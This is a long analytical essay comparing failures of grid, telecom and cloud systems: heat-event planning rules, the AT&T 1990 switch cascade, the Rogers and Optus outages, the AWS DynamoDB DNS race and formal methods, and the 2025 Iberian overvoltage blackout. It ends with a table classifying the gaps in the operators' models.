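EOP-012 covers individual plants. In Order 896 (2023), FERC told NERC to write a rule for the transmission network as well, and it approved the result, TPL-008, in 2025. TPL-008 requires planners to study how the grid would perform in benchmark heat and cold events. These events must come from at least 40 years of temperature data and be among the 20 most extreme in their zone by three-day average temperature.

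This is a better basis than a percentile of hours, because it keeps whole events and covers a region at once. A 40-year record ending in 2025 includes the 1989 storm, though not the one in 1983. But a planner can comply by choosing the 20th most extreme event, and a three-day average over a wide zone hides short or local extremes. The rule also excludes any event more severe than those in the record. In the Pacific Northwest, a planner who followed it in 2020 and picked the hottest event would have studied a heat wave several degrees cooler than the one in 2021.

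### Looking for limits outside the record

Climate models can simulate many more years of weather than anyone has observed. Philip and colleagues used one that supplied 4,090 simulated years, enough to count 1,000-year events instead of extrapolating to them. They suggest using large collections of such simulations, called ensembles, to test the statistical methods that worked poorly for the heat wave.

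More simulated years reduce sampling error but not errors in the model. Philip and colleagues list a shape parameter of −0.19 to −0.17 for a Canadian model with 50 simulations, and −0.28 to −0.23 for a German model with ten. Both models passed their checks against observations, yet the ranges don't overlap. Combined with each model's scale parameter, the central values put the upper limit about 10 degrees above the location parameter in the Canadian model and about 6 degrees above it in the German one. Someone who needs a sound premise would have to assume at least the 10-degree limit, and a third model might give a higher one.

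Machine-learned weather models can produce large ensembles with much less computation. In *Huge Ensembles* (2025), Mahesh and colleagues used one to produce 7,424 forecasts from each day of the summer of 2023. But these models learn from the same few decades of weather that planners want to look beyond, so they may share that record's limits. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast storms of that strength. It did better when the training data included strong storms from other oceans, so it could generalize across regions, but not to storms stronger than any in its training data.

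Physics may offer a firmer limit for heat. Zhang and Boos (2023) calculated an upper bound on surface temperature over land in the middle latitudes. When air near the ground becomes hot and moist enough relative to the air several kilometers above, it rises and forms clouds and rain, which stop the surface from heating further. Unlike the 35.5 degree limit, this one comes from a known mechanism. But it depends on the humidity at the surface and the temperature of the higher air, which is also warming, so planners would have to bound both.

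## Telecom and cloud outages that spread through the network's own software

Software faults have cut off whole telephone and cloud networks, and some of them spread through features that engineers had added to help the network recover. This happened even though an exact world model should be easier to build for a telephone network than for a power grid. Telephone and cloud companies write most of the rules that their systems follow, while grid planners have to estimate how hot or cold the weather can get.

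### How recovering switches shut down their neighbors

In 1990 AT&T carried more than 70% of American long-distance traffic through 114 computerized switches. If one failed, the others could route calls around it. On the afternoon of January 15 the switches began shutting one another down, and about half of all long-distance calls failed, as Sims reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (1990). The disruption lasted nine hours and blocked more than 50 million calls, according to Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995).

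AT&T's director of technology development, Larry Seese, explained the sequence to a trade magazine, in an account that Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reproduces:

1. Equipment attached to the New York switch developed a fault. The switch told its neighbors to stop sending calls and reset itself, which took four to six seconds.
2. It returned to service and began sending calls. Under the old software it would also have sent a message saying that it was working again. An update in December had sped this up by letting neighbors infer the recovery from the first call they received.
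3. Each neighbor began updating its records to show that New York was back. If another call message arrived during the update, the neighbor's software failed, and the neighbor shut itself down to contain the problem.
4. That neighbor announced that it was out of service, reset, and came back with calls of its own, which shut down other switches in the same way.

Burke traces the fault to one misplaced line, a "break" statement in a C program. When a call message arrived from a switch marked as out of service, the program checked whether a buffer was empty. If it was, the program marked the sender as working and processed the message, which included setting pointers to the message's optional data. If an earlier message still occupied the buffer, the program should have skipped only the marking. Instead it reached the "break" statement, which exits the whole enclosing block, so it also skipped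 setting the pointers. It then started processing the optional data without them and overwrote information the switch needed. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same software, and another closely timed pair of messages shut it down too.

AT&T had tested the update, and it had run through the busy Christmas season. A rough calculation shows how the fault could stay hidden for a month and then spread quickly. The two messages had to arrive less than about ten milliseconds apart. Suppose a restarting switch sends calls to all 113 others, and each has a chance p of receiving two messages that close together. One restart then shuts down about 113p more switches, so the failure spreads if p is above about 0.9%. AT&T carried about 115 million calls a day. If these were spread evenly over the day and between switches, each switch would send a call to any other about once every ten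 seconds, and p would be only about 0.1%. But a switch that has just restarted sends its backlog of calls close together, which could raise p enough for the failure to spread.

This also explains how AT&T ended the outage without fixing the code. Its engineers reduced the number of messages on the signaling network, so fewer arrived close together. AT&T said traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday, according to BTW Media, so heavy demand did not cause the outage.

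### The filter that Rogers deleted

Rogers Communications runs one of Canada's national networks. On July 8, 2022, more than 12 million of its customers lost mobile, internet and home telephone service, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it fully. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to a routine upgrade.

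Routers exchange information about which routes they can use to reach other parts of a network. At Rogers, the distribution routers held routes for the whole internet, and a filter kept them from passing all of these to the core routers. At 4:43 a.m. staff deleted the filter while tidying up the configuration. The extra routes used up the core routers' memory and processing power, and within two minutes the core was failing. Mobile and fixed services both went down because they depended on the core.

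Xona Partners found no flaw in the network's overall architecture, which was typical for a large carrier. However, the core routers had no limit on how many routes each would accept. The industry already recommended such limits because other carriers had made similar mistakes.

Rogers also had a procedure that should have caught the error. The company had rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but after the first five phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth to "Low". Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. Five successes are weak evidence of safety even if every phase carries the same risk. With a 45% chance of failure per phase, five in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The sixth phase also differed from the earlier ones because it deleted a route filter, which the industry normally treats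 as dangerous.

The repair was slow because the engineers' tools depended on the network they were trying to fix. Rogers managed its routers through a separate management network, but that network ran over the same core. Remote staff could not log in, and the operations center had no backup connection from another carrier. Many employees could not call each other until Rogers sent out SIM cards from competitors. Staff had to reach the routers in person and took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had also made several other changes that night, so they did not know which one to undo.

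Rogers has since added the missing limits and built a management network that does not depend on the core. It also decided to give its mobile network a separate core, which was unfinished at the time of the review.

### Lost emergency calls

Rogers' radio towers kept working during the outage, which made it harder for its customers to reach 911. A phone that finds no signal from its own carrier can place an emergency call through a competitor, but most Rogers phones still detected their own network and stayed on it. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones switched carriers automatically. The public version of the review withholds the number of calls.

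AT&T's mobile network failed on February 22, 2024. The FCC (2024), the American telecommunications regulator, reports that the outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and kept more than 25,000 calls from reaching 911 centers. Android Authority (2024) reports that an equipment configuration error made the network enter a "protect mode", which disconnected every device to protect other services. AT&T reversed the change within two hours but needed over 12 hours to restore service, because so many phones tried to register again at once. Rogers had avoided a similar surge of registrations in 2022 by limiting how fast phones could reconnect.

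Optus, an Australian carrier, has had two serious failures. After the first, on November 8, 2023, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure. One was to establish a custodian to oversee the emergency number from end to end. The telecommunications regulator also investigated whether Optus had followed the rules on emergency calls.

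The second failure, at Optus on September 18, 2025, was hard to notice because a monitor that counted all calls together would have shown almost nothing wrong. Engineers shut down equipment for a firewall upgrade without first redirecting its traffic. For almost 14 hours, ordinary calls were rerouted but emergency calls were not, RNZ (2025) reports. About three-quarters of more than 600 emergency calls on that part of the network failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. An independent review connected two deaths to the failed calls, Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports. When Optus told the government that afternoon, it mentioned at most 10 calls, according to Chisholm, a senior official, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

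### The race that emptied a DNS record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many of its own services rely on its database, DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a working machine. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, DNS stopped returning addresses for DynamoDB in the northern Virginia region.

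AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the automation that maintained these records. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for distributing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran in separate locations, and each tried to install the latest plan. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors used a lock to take turns. That night one of them failed to get the lock several times in a row, waited after each attempt, and fell far behind the others. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

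| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Active plan |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that plan 110 is newer than the active one, then waits | – | 109 |
| Waits | Installs plan 145 | 145 |
| Waits | Starts clearing out plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| Installs plan 110 | – | 110 |
| – | Deletes plan 110 | None |

The slow Enactor had made its check only once, at the start, and by the time it acted the result was out of date.

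The next plan should have repaired the record within moments. But each update also saved a pointer to the previously active plan so that operators could return to it, and the software could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed. Saving the pointer and applying the new plan had to succeed or fail together, so every later update failed.

Engineers then had two problems similar to those Rogers' staff had faced. Hundreds of alarms went off at once, and it took 15 minutes to find the one that identified the cause. Many of their repair tools also worked through the Enactor, which was the broken component. The designers had missed this circular dependence, although they had removed another. Other AWS teams keep their locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team stored its lock in the DNS service so that recovering the database would not depend on the database itself.

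### A recovery that failed by itself

Engineers restored the DNS record at 2:25 a.m., but most of the disruption came from the recovery, and AWS did not return to normal until 2:20 p.m.

AWS tracks its physical servers through leases, which a management program has to renew every few minutes. The program needed the DynamoDB database to do this, so leases expired throughout the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Each attempt took so long that it timed out and joined the queue again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it.

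In a hypothetical example, a program can complete 100 renewals a second, divides its capacity equally among all waiting requests, and abandons any request after 60 seconds. If 5,000 requests arrive together, they all finish in 50 seconds. If 10,000 arrive together, they would need 100 seconds, so they all time out, start again and never finish. Admitting 5,000 at a time clears the backlog in 100 seconds. AWS's engineers did something similar at 4:14 a.m., when they limited incoming work and restarted some machines to empty their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

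The new servers then started faster than the network could connect them. Automatic health checks treated the unconnected servers as broken and removed them from service, then put them back when the next check passed. This extra work slowed the health checks and triggered automatic failovers, which removed more capacity. Engineers turned the failovers off at 9:36 a.m. to return the healthy machines to service.

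### What Amazon had formally specified

Amazon's engineers have used formal specification since 2011. They often write in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing every step a system is allowed to take. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of steps for one that breaks a stated rule. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes the use of these methods on ten large systems, including the part of DynamoDB that copies data between data centers. In DynamoDB, the model checker found a fault that could have lost customers' data and that took at least 35 steps to trigger. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it.

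A week after the 2025 outage, people outside Amazon could not tell whether the DNS automation had a formal model. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, on a TLA+ mailing list, Kuppe quoted a 2022 Amazon paper saying that engineers had specified the core replication protocol, which is a different component. Howard confirmed in his talk that DynamoDB had many formal models but none for the DNS automation.

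Howard's team built a model afterward, with help from the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q. It showed that the original design was correct, but the running code had drifted from that design in small details, which caused the race. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model made when the system was new would not have caught the fault. That is true if engineers check the model only once. Newcombe and colleagues describe rechecking a model whenever the design changes, but this works only if engineers notice that they are changing the design, and they may not notice when the changes are small code edits.

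Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they did not know whether their code matched the verified design, and knew of no tool that could check this for systems as large as theirs. Tools have improved since then. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe PObserve, a runtime monitor that compares a system's logs with its specification. Howard's team had Amazon Q compare the new model with the production code. It found the differences that caused the race, along with others that were only simplifications in the model.

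Two outsiders showed that the race is easy to find for someone who knows where to look. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a small model from Amazon's summary and added the rule that no process may delete the active plan, which the checker found could be violated. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, had ChatGPT translate that model into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as a single uninterrupted step, and the race disappeared. It came back when Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The one-step version is not a sound overapproximation, because it leaves out the delays that occur between a real Enactor's steps.

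### Which of these faults a formal model would catch

Most of the parts in these outages behaved as their designers intended. AT&T's misplaced line is the clearest exception. At Amazon, Surfing Complexity lists five features that contributed to the race, including the lock, the clean-up and the saved pointer for rollbacks, and all five were meant to make the system more reliable. Tests of each part could pass because the failures required an unusual delay or a sudden load. Howard said engineers might run a test of this code a million times without seeing the order of events that caused the failure.

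A model checker is good at finding unusual orders of events, so a complete model would have caught several of these faults, provided that it included the right things:

| Fault | What the model would have to include | Would checking find it? |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | The code itself, with messages arriving at any interval | Yes, though a model of the design alone could miss it |
| Rogers, 2022 | The router settings and how many routes the core can hold | Yes |
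| Optus, 2025 | The path of emergency calls during the upgrade, as a separate requirement | Yes |
| AWS, the DNS race | The separate steps in the deployed code | Yes |
| AWS, the lease renewals | Processing speeds, time limits and the size of the backlog | Only if those figures were realistic |
| AT&T Mobility, the slow recovery | How many phones reconnect at once, and how fast | Only if those figures were realistic |

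In the last two cases, every request and retry follows the rules, so a checker has no faulty step to find. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to use formal tools to predict this kind of overload in a real system. A decade later, Brooker and Desai still describe the available methods as expensive and at an early stage, and Amazon increasingly relies on simulation. These cases most resemble a power grid, where a safety proof also depends on measured quantities such as how much current a line can carry.

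For the other faults, software has an advantage over a power grid. The companies already had the code and settings, so finding these faults didn't require a longer weather record or better physics. The difficulty was the number of possible combinations, which computers can search.

Software is also easier to stop than a power grid. Before Amazon's engineers understood the race condition, they turned off the DNS automation worldwide, and customers outside northern Virginia kept connecting through the existing records. Grid operators can't freeze a grid like this because supply has to match demand every second. But freezing a system preserves whatever state it is in, and the automation in northern Virginia was already stuck on an empty record.

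## The 2025 Iberian blackout and a cascade of rising voltage

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage on Spain's grid rose too high. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, it was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The 1989 failure in Québec, by contrast, was a voltage collapse.

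Digital Substation reports that the blackout cut off the entire demand of both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's findings, reports that operators had fully restored Portugal's grid by 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's by about 4:00 a.m., though some customers waited longer for power. According to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), Spain was supplying about half its demand by 11:32 p.m. on the day of the blackout and 99.95% by 7 a.m.

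### Why lightly loaded lines raise the voltage

Voltage depends on the balance of reactive power, much as frequency depends on the balance of ordinary power. If some equipment produces more reactive power than the rest absorbs, the voltage rises.

A power line does both. Its voltage creates an electric field around the wires, which produces reactive power whether or not anyone is using the line. Its current creates a magnetic field, which absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. For a line at voltage V that carries an amount P of ordinary power, the net production is roughly

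Q = BV² − XP²/V²

Here B depends on the line's capacitance, and X is its reactance, the part of its impedance that comes from the magnetic field. Take a 400-kilovolt line whose electric field produces 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and whose reactance is 30 ohms. At 1,000 megawatts the magnetic field absorbs about 188 megavars, so the line absorbs 128 overall. At 200 megawatts the magnetic field absorbs only 8, and the line produces 52. The grid now has 180 megavars more to get rid of, although nobody has switched anything on or off. (The figures are illustrative.)

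Voltages therefore tend to run high in spring, when demand is low. Operators can respond by disconnecting lines or by connecting shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. A reactor is either on or off, so other equipment has to make the fine adjustments, mainly generators that measure the voltage and absorb more reactive power as it rises. Spain's rules required this of large conventional plants. Renewable plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output. If a solar farm halved its output, it also absorbed half as much reactive power, even when the voltage was rising.

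### The oscillations after noon

At 12:30 that day, renewable plants were supplying 82% of Spain's generation. The grid had just come through two oscillations, or rhythmic swings in voltage, frequency and power flow. The first began at 12:03, repeated about every 1.6 seconds and moved the voltage by about 30 kilovolts in the worst places. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator's own account, traces it to a probable control fault at one solar plant in the province of Badajoz. ENTSO-E's panel also traced it to power converters in southern Spain. The second, at 12:19, was slower and followed a pattern well known to engineers, in which Spain and Portugal swing against central Europe, which swings against Turkey.

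Growing oscillations can split a grid, so Red Eléctrica followed a protocol it had agreed with the French operator. It reconnected seven high-voltage lines to strengthen the connections within the grid, cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 megawatts to 1,000, and began cutting exports to Portugal. These measures stopped both oscillations, but they spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage. Solar plants in the south made much of the cut in exports by reducing their output, and they then absorbed less reactive power.

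The oscillations had also lowered the average voltage, so control room staff disconnected eight shunt reactors. They connected five as the voltage recovered, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Staff had to switch reactors by hand. They had also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but it could not be ready before 2 p.m.

### Ninety seconds

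| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising across Spain. Over the next minute large renewable plants cut about 500 megawatts, and about 525 megawatts of smaller generation drops out |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to trip, 928 megawatts |
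| 12:33:18 | The voltage at one plant reaches 443.8 kilovolts, more than generators have to withstand |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

The voltage at the Olmedilla substation had already risen from 413 to 428 kilovolts before the Granada transformer tripped. The plants behind that transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars, and when they disconnected, the voltage there rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Their loss also reduced the power flowing on the lines running north, which raised the voltage further.

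Each trip made others more likely. If a rise of 1 kilovolt trips enough generation to add another g kilovolts, the total rise is 1/(1 − g) kilovolts, by the same arithmetic as for the loop between gas and electricity in Texas. The total has no limit once g reaches 1. Many plants had relays set to trip at similar voltages, so g probably increased sharply as the voltage approached those settings.

As Spain lost generation, it went from exporting power to France to importing 3,807 megawatts. Its generators then slipped out of step with those on the other side of the Pyrenees, and the frequency fell. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, first disconnecting nearly 2,600 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants. Load shedding had saved the Texas grid in 2021, but in Spain it further reduced the power on the lines and pushed the voltage up. This backup controller was based on a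 model in which the danger is too little generation, and it had no response to a voltage cascade. Meanwhile, the direct-current link kept sending 1,000 megawatts to France because operators had fixed its output to calm the oscillations.

### What the operator counted on

Red Eléctrica knew that renewable plants would not respond to voltage, so each day it calculated how many conventional units it needed to compensate. It scheduled ten for April 28. The plan depended on those units following the rules. By Red Eléctrica's own account, most of them did not absorb enough reactive power, and voltages were higher than it expected.

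The rules were weak. They required a conventional plant to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, but did not specify how fast it should respond and set no financial penalty for falling short. Several large plants missed even the 75% requirement. Full compliance would not have guaranteed much either. If ten plants each match the reference 75% of the time, independently of one another, all ten do so at once only about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). A planner who counts every compliant plant as fully available is therefore assuming more than the rules require.

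Small generators created a different error because Red Eléctrica could not observe plants below 1 megawatt, which include rooftop solar panels. When a rooftop system trips, the household draws its power from the grid instead, so the control room sees demand rise. Red Eléctrica later found an unexplained increase in demand of about 845 megawatts in the minutes after the oscillations, and attributed nearly 700 of it to small generators. In the last minute before the Granada trip, net demand on local networks rose by another 317 megawatts. Data from two makers of solar inverters showed that rooftop systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose, but the panel attributed only part of the 317 megawatts to those trips.

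Protection settings were the other large gap. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the Granada transformer tripped with 417.9 kilovolts on its grid side. That is an ordinary voltage for a 400-kilovolt grid, and the overvoltage was on the plant's side. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. For example, a ratio that converts 390 kilovolts to 230 would convert 418 to about 247, which could be enough to trip a relay on a 220-kilovolt network.

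Even correct settings would have left only a small voltage margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect just 5 kilovolts above the grid's limit, and others had no margin at all. Red Eléctrica points out that these thresholds were minimums and that the rules did not tell owners to disconnect at them. It says relays need a margin of at least 2% above the grid's limit, or about 9 kilovolts, to allow for measurement errors. The panel found relays set below the required thresholds, some with no time delay to let a brief spike pass.

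In 2011, Arizona's operators relied on unstated assumptions about a neighbor's transformers. In 2025, Spain had a written contract between the grid and its generators, but nobody was checking whether the generators complied with it.

### Security studies before and simulations after

One of the ten scheduled units, in the southwest, broke down on the evening of April 27, and Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight. Gouverneur reports that on the morning of the blackout, Red Eléctrica concluded from security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Its studies also led it to limit renewable output in several areas, because losing one line there would have overloaded others.

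There were some signs of trouble before the blackout. Power companies told the government's committee that voltages had been unstable on January 31, March 19, and April 22 and 24. On the morning of April 28, voltages at some substations rose by about 30 kilovolts in five minutes, and two transformers that supply railways tripped. Red Eléctrica now considers that episode a possible prelude to the later trips, but maintains that at noon nothing could have "remotely predicted" what followed.

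The operator's main defense is that the event went far beyond the N-1 rule. It lists the failures in order and counts up to N-12, which makes the blackout look more improbable than it was. Several of the twelve were trips caused by rising voltage, so they were consequences of one process. Another was the conventional plants' poor performance, which the operator could have included in its studies from the start. There is also no obvious way to apply the N-1 count to ten units that are all running but delivering less than expected.

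The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid, because generation tripped too quickly. Red Eléctrica also simulated the event with the direct-current link in its normal mode, in which the flow adjusts to conditions on the grid. Its report, *Incidente 28 abril 2025*, estimates that more than 12,000 megawatts of generation would still have disconnected within five seconds.

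These simulations rest on incomplete data. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that it could not determine why some plants tripped because their owners had no fault recordings. Many clocks also disagreed by more than the time between events. The data are probably good enough to show that more voltage control would have helped, but they are weaker evidence of how much the grid needed.

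A monitor that checked only for voltages above 435 kilovolts would have given at most a few seconds' notice, since the transmission grid appears to have stayed below that limit until about 12:33:18. Comparing the reactive power each plant delivered with its reference would have been more useful, because the two already differed before the voltage left its permitted range. The panel recommended that operators be able to see their reactive reserves in real time.

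### Who was responsible?

ENTSO-E's panel did not assign liability, and the parties have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence.

Red Eléctrica blames the generators, citing the measured shortfall at conventional plants and trips at voltages the plants should have withstood. It also says that renewable plants missed their power-factor requirements about 22% of the time. The utilities blame Red Eléctrica's planning, according to Reuters' *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says* (2025). The failure to replace the unit supports their view, as does the panel's finding that reactors which could have absorbed reactive power were idle. AELEC, the utilities' association, supplied control-room transcripts for a study by an economic consultancy and INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute. The researchers called their conclusions preliminary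 and noted that Red Eléctrica alone held some of the data they needed.

Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reads the Spanish government committee's report as faulting both Red Eléctrica's planning and the plants that disconnected too early. But the committee also acknowledged that the rules neither required renewable plants to control voltage nor allowed them to, although the plants had been technically capable of it for years. Red Eléctrica had proposed new rules and was waiting for approval. A related proposal, on the voltages that plants have to tolerate, had been pending since 2021. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) treats this delay as a lesson about slow governance.

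None of the investigators was entirely independent of the dispute. A government minister chaired the Spanish committee. The utilities criticized ENTSO-E's panel for including members from Red Eléctrica and Spain's energy regulator, although experts from two unaffected grid operators led it. Red Eléctrica (2026) says that the official reports confirmed its conclusions. They did confirm its account of the sequence of events and the generators' failings, but the panel also listed manual switching of reactors and Spain's wide voltage limit among the causes.

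The strongest criticism of Red Eléctrica is that it knew the rules were weak and had proposed replacing them, yet still planned as if plants would deliver in full. It had less control over the rules themselves and over the protection settings, which belonged to hundreds of owners.

### Was renewable energy to blame?

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its planned closure of nuclear plants. Some evidence supports these doubts. Most of the generation running that day could not respond to voltage, solar plants changed their output within seconds as market prices moved, and the first large plants to trip were wind and solar.

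The government and ENTSO-E reject the conclusion that Spain had too much renewable energy, and the evidence mostly supports them. Regulation required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, and they could have helped hold the voltage down if the rules had let them. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. Running more conventional plants would have helped only if they had performed better than those already running. But one cause of the blackout was that Spain had connected a great deal of new renewable generation under rules written for a grid in which other plants controlled the voltage.

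### North Macedonia, three weeks later

High voltage caused another national blackout on May 18, 2025, in North Macedonia. At 4:59 that Sunday morning, overvoltage separated the country's 400-kilovolt network from the 110-kilovolt network that supplies its customers. ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025) reports a loss of about 79% of national demand, and the operator finished restoring the grid at 7:47. Neighboring Bulgaria's grid was in a state of alert for eight hours that day because of high voltages.

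ENTSO-E's *Incident in the power system of North Macedonia on May 18th* (2025) reports that demand and cross-border flows were both very low before the incident. Lines produce the most surplus reactive power under these conditions. A separate expert panel, whose findings ENTSO-E published in April 2026, concluded that the operator had been running its grid above the 420-kilovolt limit and that every transformer between the two networks then tripped.

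This was a simpler failure than Spain's, since the grid was already outside its stated limits before the transformers tripped. It also happened at an hour when solar panels produce almost nothing, which is further evidence that overvoltage can cause a blackout without a large share of solar power. The panel recommended a plan to reduce high voltages across southeastern Europe, because one country's operator can't fully control voltage that neighboring grids are also raising.

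### What remains to be done

Red Eléctrica has applied stricter operating standards since April 30, 2025, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that the Spanish government has taken several measures. ENTSO-E's panel nevertheless made 23 recommendations in March 2026, 13 of them directly linked to the causes. It still wanted Spain to:

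- keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts
- switch shunt reactors automatically
- have generators respond to voltage wherever possible instead of running at a fixed power factor
- check that plants' protection settings match the rules
- redesign its emergency defenses to deal with fast changes in voltage

The panel considers all of this possible with existing technology. Some of it mostly requires changing settings and rules. Changes to small solar systems will probably take longer, because the panel wants these systems to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage, and engineers still need to study how existing rooftop systems behave. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

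## What the models missed, compared across the cases

Spain's grid operator counted on power plants that did not perform as the rules required. That is a different mistake from leaving out a hazard or losing track of which lines are in service, and it needs a different repair. The failures described so far involve eight kinds of gap:

- A hazard left out. New Zealand's operator considered magnetic storms a low risk and had not tested that view.
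- A range too narrow. The model includes the hazard, but not at the strength it reached, as with the relay limits in Québec.
- Dependence treated as independence. One cause produces many failures that the model treats as separate, as cold did in Texas.
- A boundary drawn too close. The trouble starts or travels outside the area the model covers, as it did for California's Imperial Irrigation District (IID) in 2011.
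- A stale or false picture of the present. The equations are right, but the data on what is in service are wrong, as at FirstEnergy in 2003.
- Components that do not behave as their data say, such as power plants that freeze above their stated minimum temperature.
- A software fault. A program or its settings do something the designers did not intend, as in Amazon's DNS automation.
- A correct warning not acted on, such as the one on IID's screen. This is not a gap in a model, but without it some failures would look like modeling errors when they were not.

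### Thirteen failures in one table

"Known" means that someone, not necessarily the operator, knew the missing fact beforehand. "Findable" means that nobody seems to have known it, but the company could have found it in its own code or settings or with a standard calculation. A dash in the last column marks a case without a reliable figure.

| Case | Main gap | Other gaps | Was the missing fact known? | First sign to point of no return |
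|---|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, 1989 | Range | Dependence | Findable, by calculating the harmonics | Under a minute |
| AT&T, 1990 | Software | Dependence | Findable, in the code | Seconds |
| New Zealand, 2001 | Hazard | None | Known, from Québec | – |
| Northeast, 2003 | False picture | Software, components, dependence, warning | Known, in neighboring control rooms | 92 to 112 minutes |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | Boundary | False picture, components, warning | Known, from a draft study | 55 minutes |
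| Texas, 2021 | Dependence | Range, components, warning | Known, from the 2011 freeze | About a week |
| Rogers, 2022 | Software | Hazard, dependence | Known, from other carriers | 2 minutes |
| Winter Storm Elliott, 2022 | Components | Range, dependence, warning | Known, from Texas | About two days |
| AT&T Mobility, 2024 | Software | Dependence | Findable, in the settings | – |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Components | Boundary, dependence, warning | Known, mostly to Red Eléctrica and plant owners | 80 seconds |
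| North Macedonia, 2025 | Warning | Dependence | Known, since the voltage was over its limit | – |
| Optus, 2025 | Hazard | False picture | Findable, in the network's settings | None |
| AWS, 2025 | Software | False picture, dependence | Findable, in the code | – |

Some of these assignments are debatable. An engineer could reasonably put the 2003 blackout under components, for example, because overgrown trees had made the line ratings wrong.

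None of the thirteen cases depended on something unknown to science. In eight, someone knew the relevant fact, and in seven of those it was missing from the operator's model. The eighth, North Macedonia, didn't require a gap in the model because the grid was already outside its limits. Six of these eight cases also included a warning that nobody acted on in time. In the other five cases, the relevant fact could have been found.

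"Unknown to science" is a strict standard, though, because scientists often knew that a danger existed without knowing how large it could get. They still dispute the strength of a 100-year magnetic storm, and engineers still need to study how rooftop solar systems behave at high voltage. The closest thing to a real unknown is why the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave was so severe, but the table omits that event because it exceeded a statistical limit rather than causing a network to fail.

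Dependence appears in ten rows but is the main gap in only one. It appears so often partly because engineers design these networks to survive single failures, so an event usually has to disable several parts at once to bring a network down.

The times in the last column are the least certain entries because they depend on what counts as the first sign. For 2003, the Task Force's chapter *How and Why the Blackout Began* starts at 12:15 p.m., with the bad data in MISO's state estimator. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (Minkel, 2008) starts with a line fault shortly after 2 p.m. The table uses 2:14 p.m., when FirstEnergy's alarms stopped.

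In all four cases with more than half an hour's notice, people failed to act on a warning. This partly follows from how the cases are classified, since people who had only seconds to respond can't be said to have ignored a warning.

### Other ways to classify the gaps

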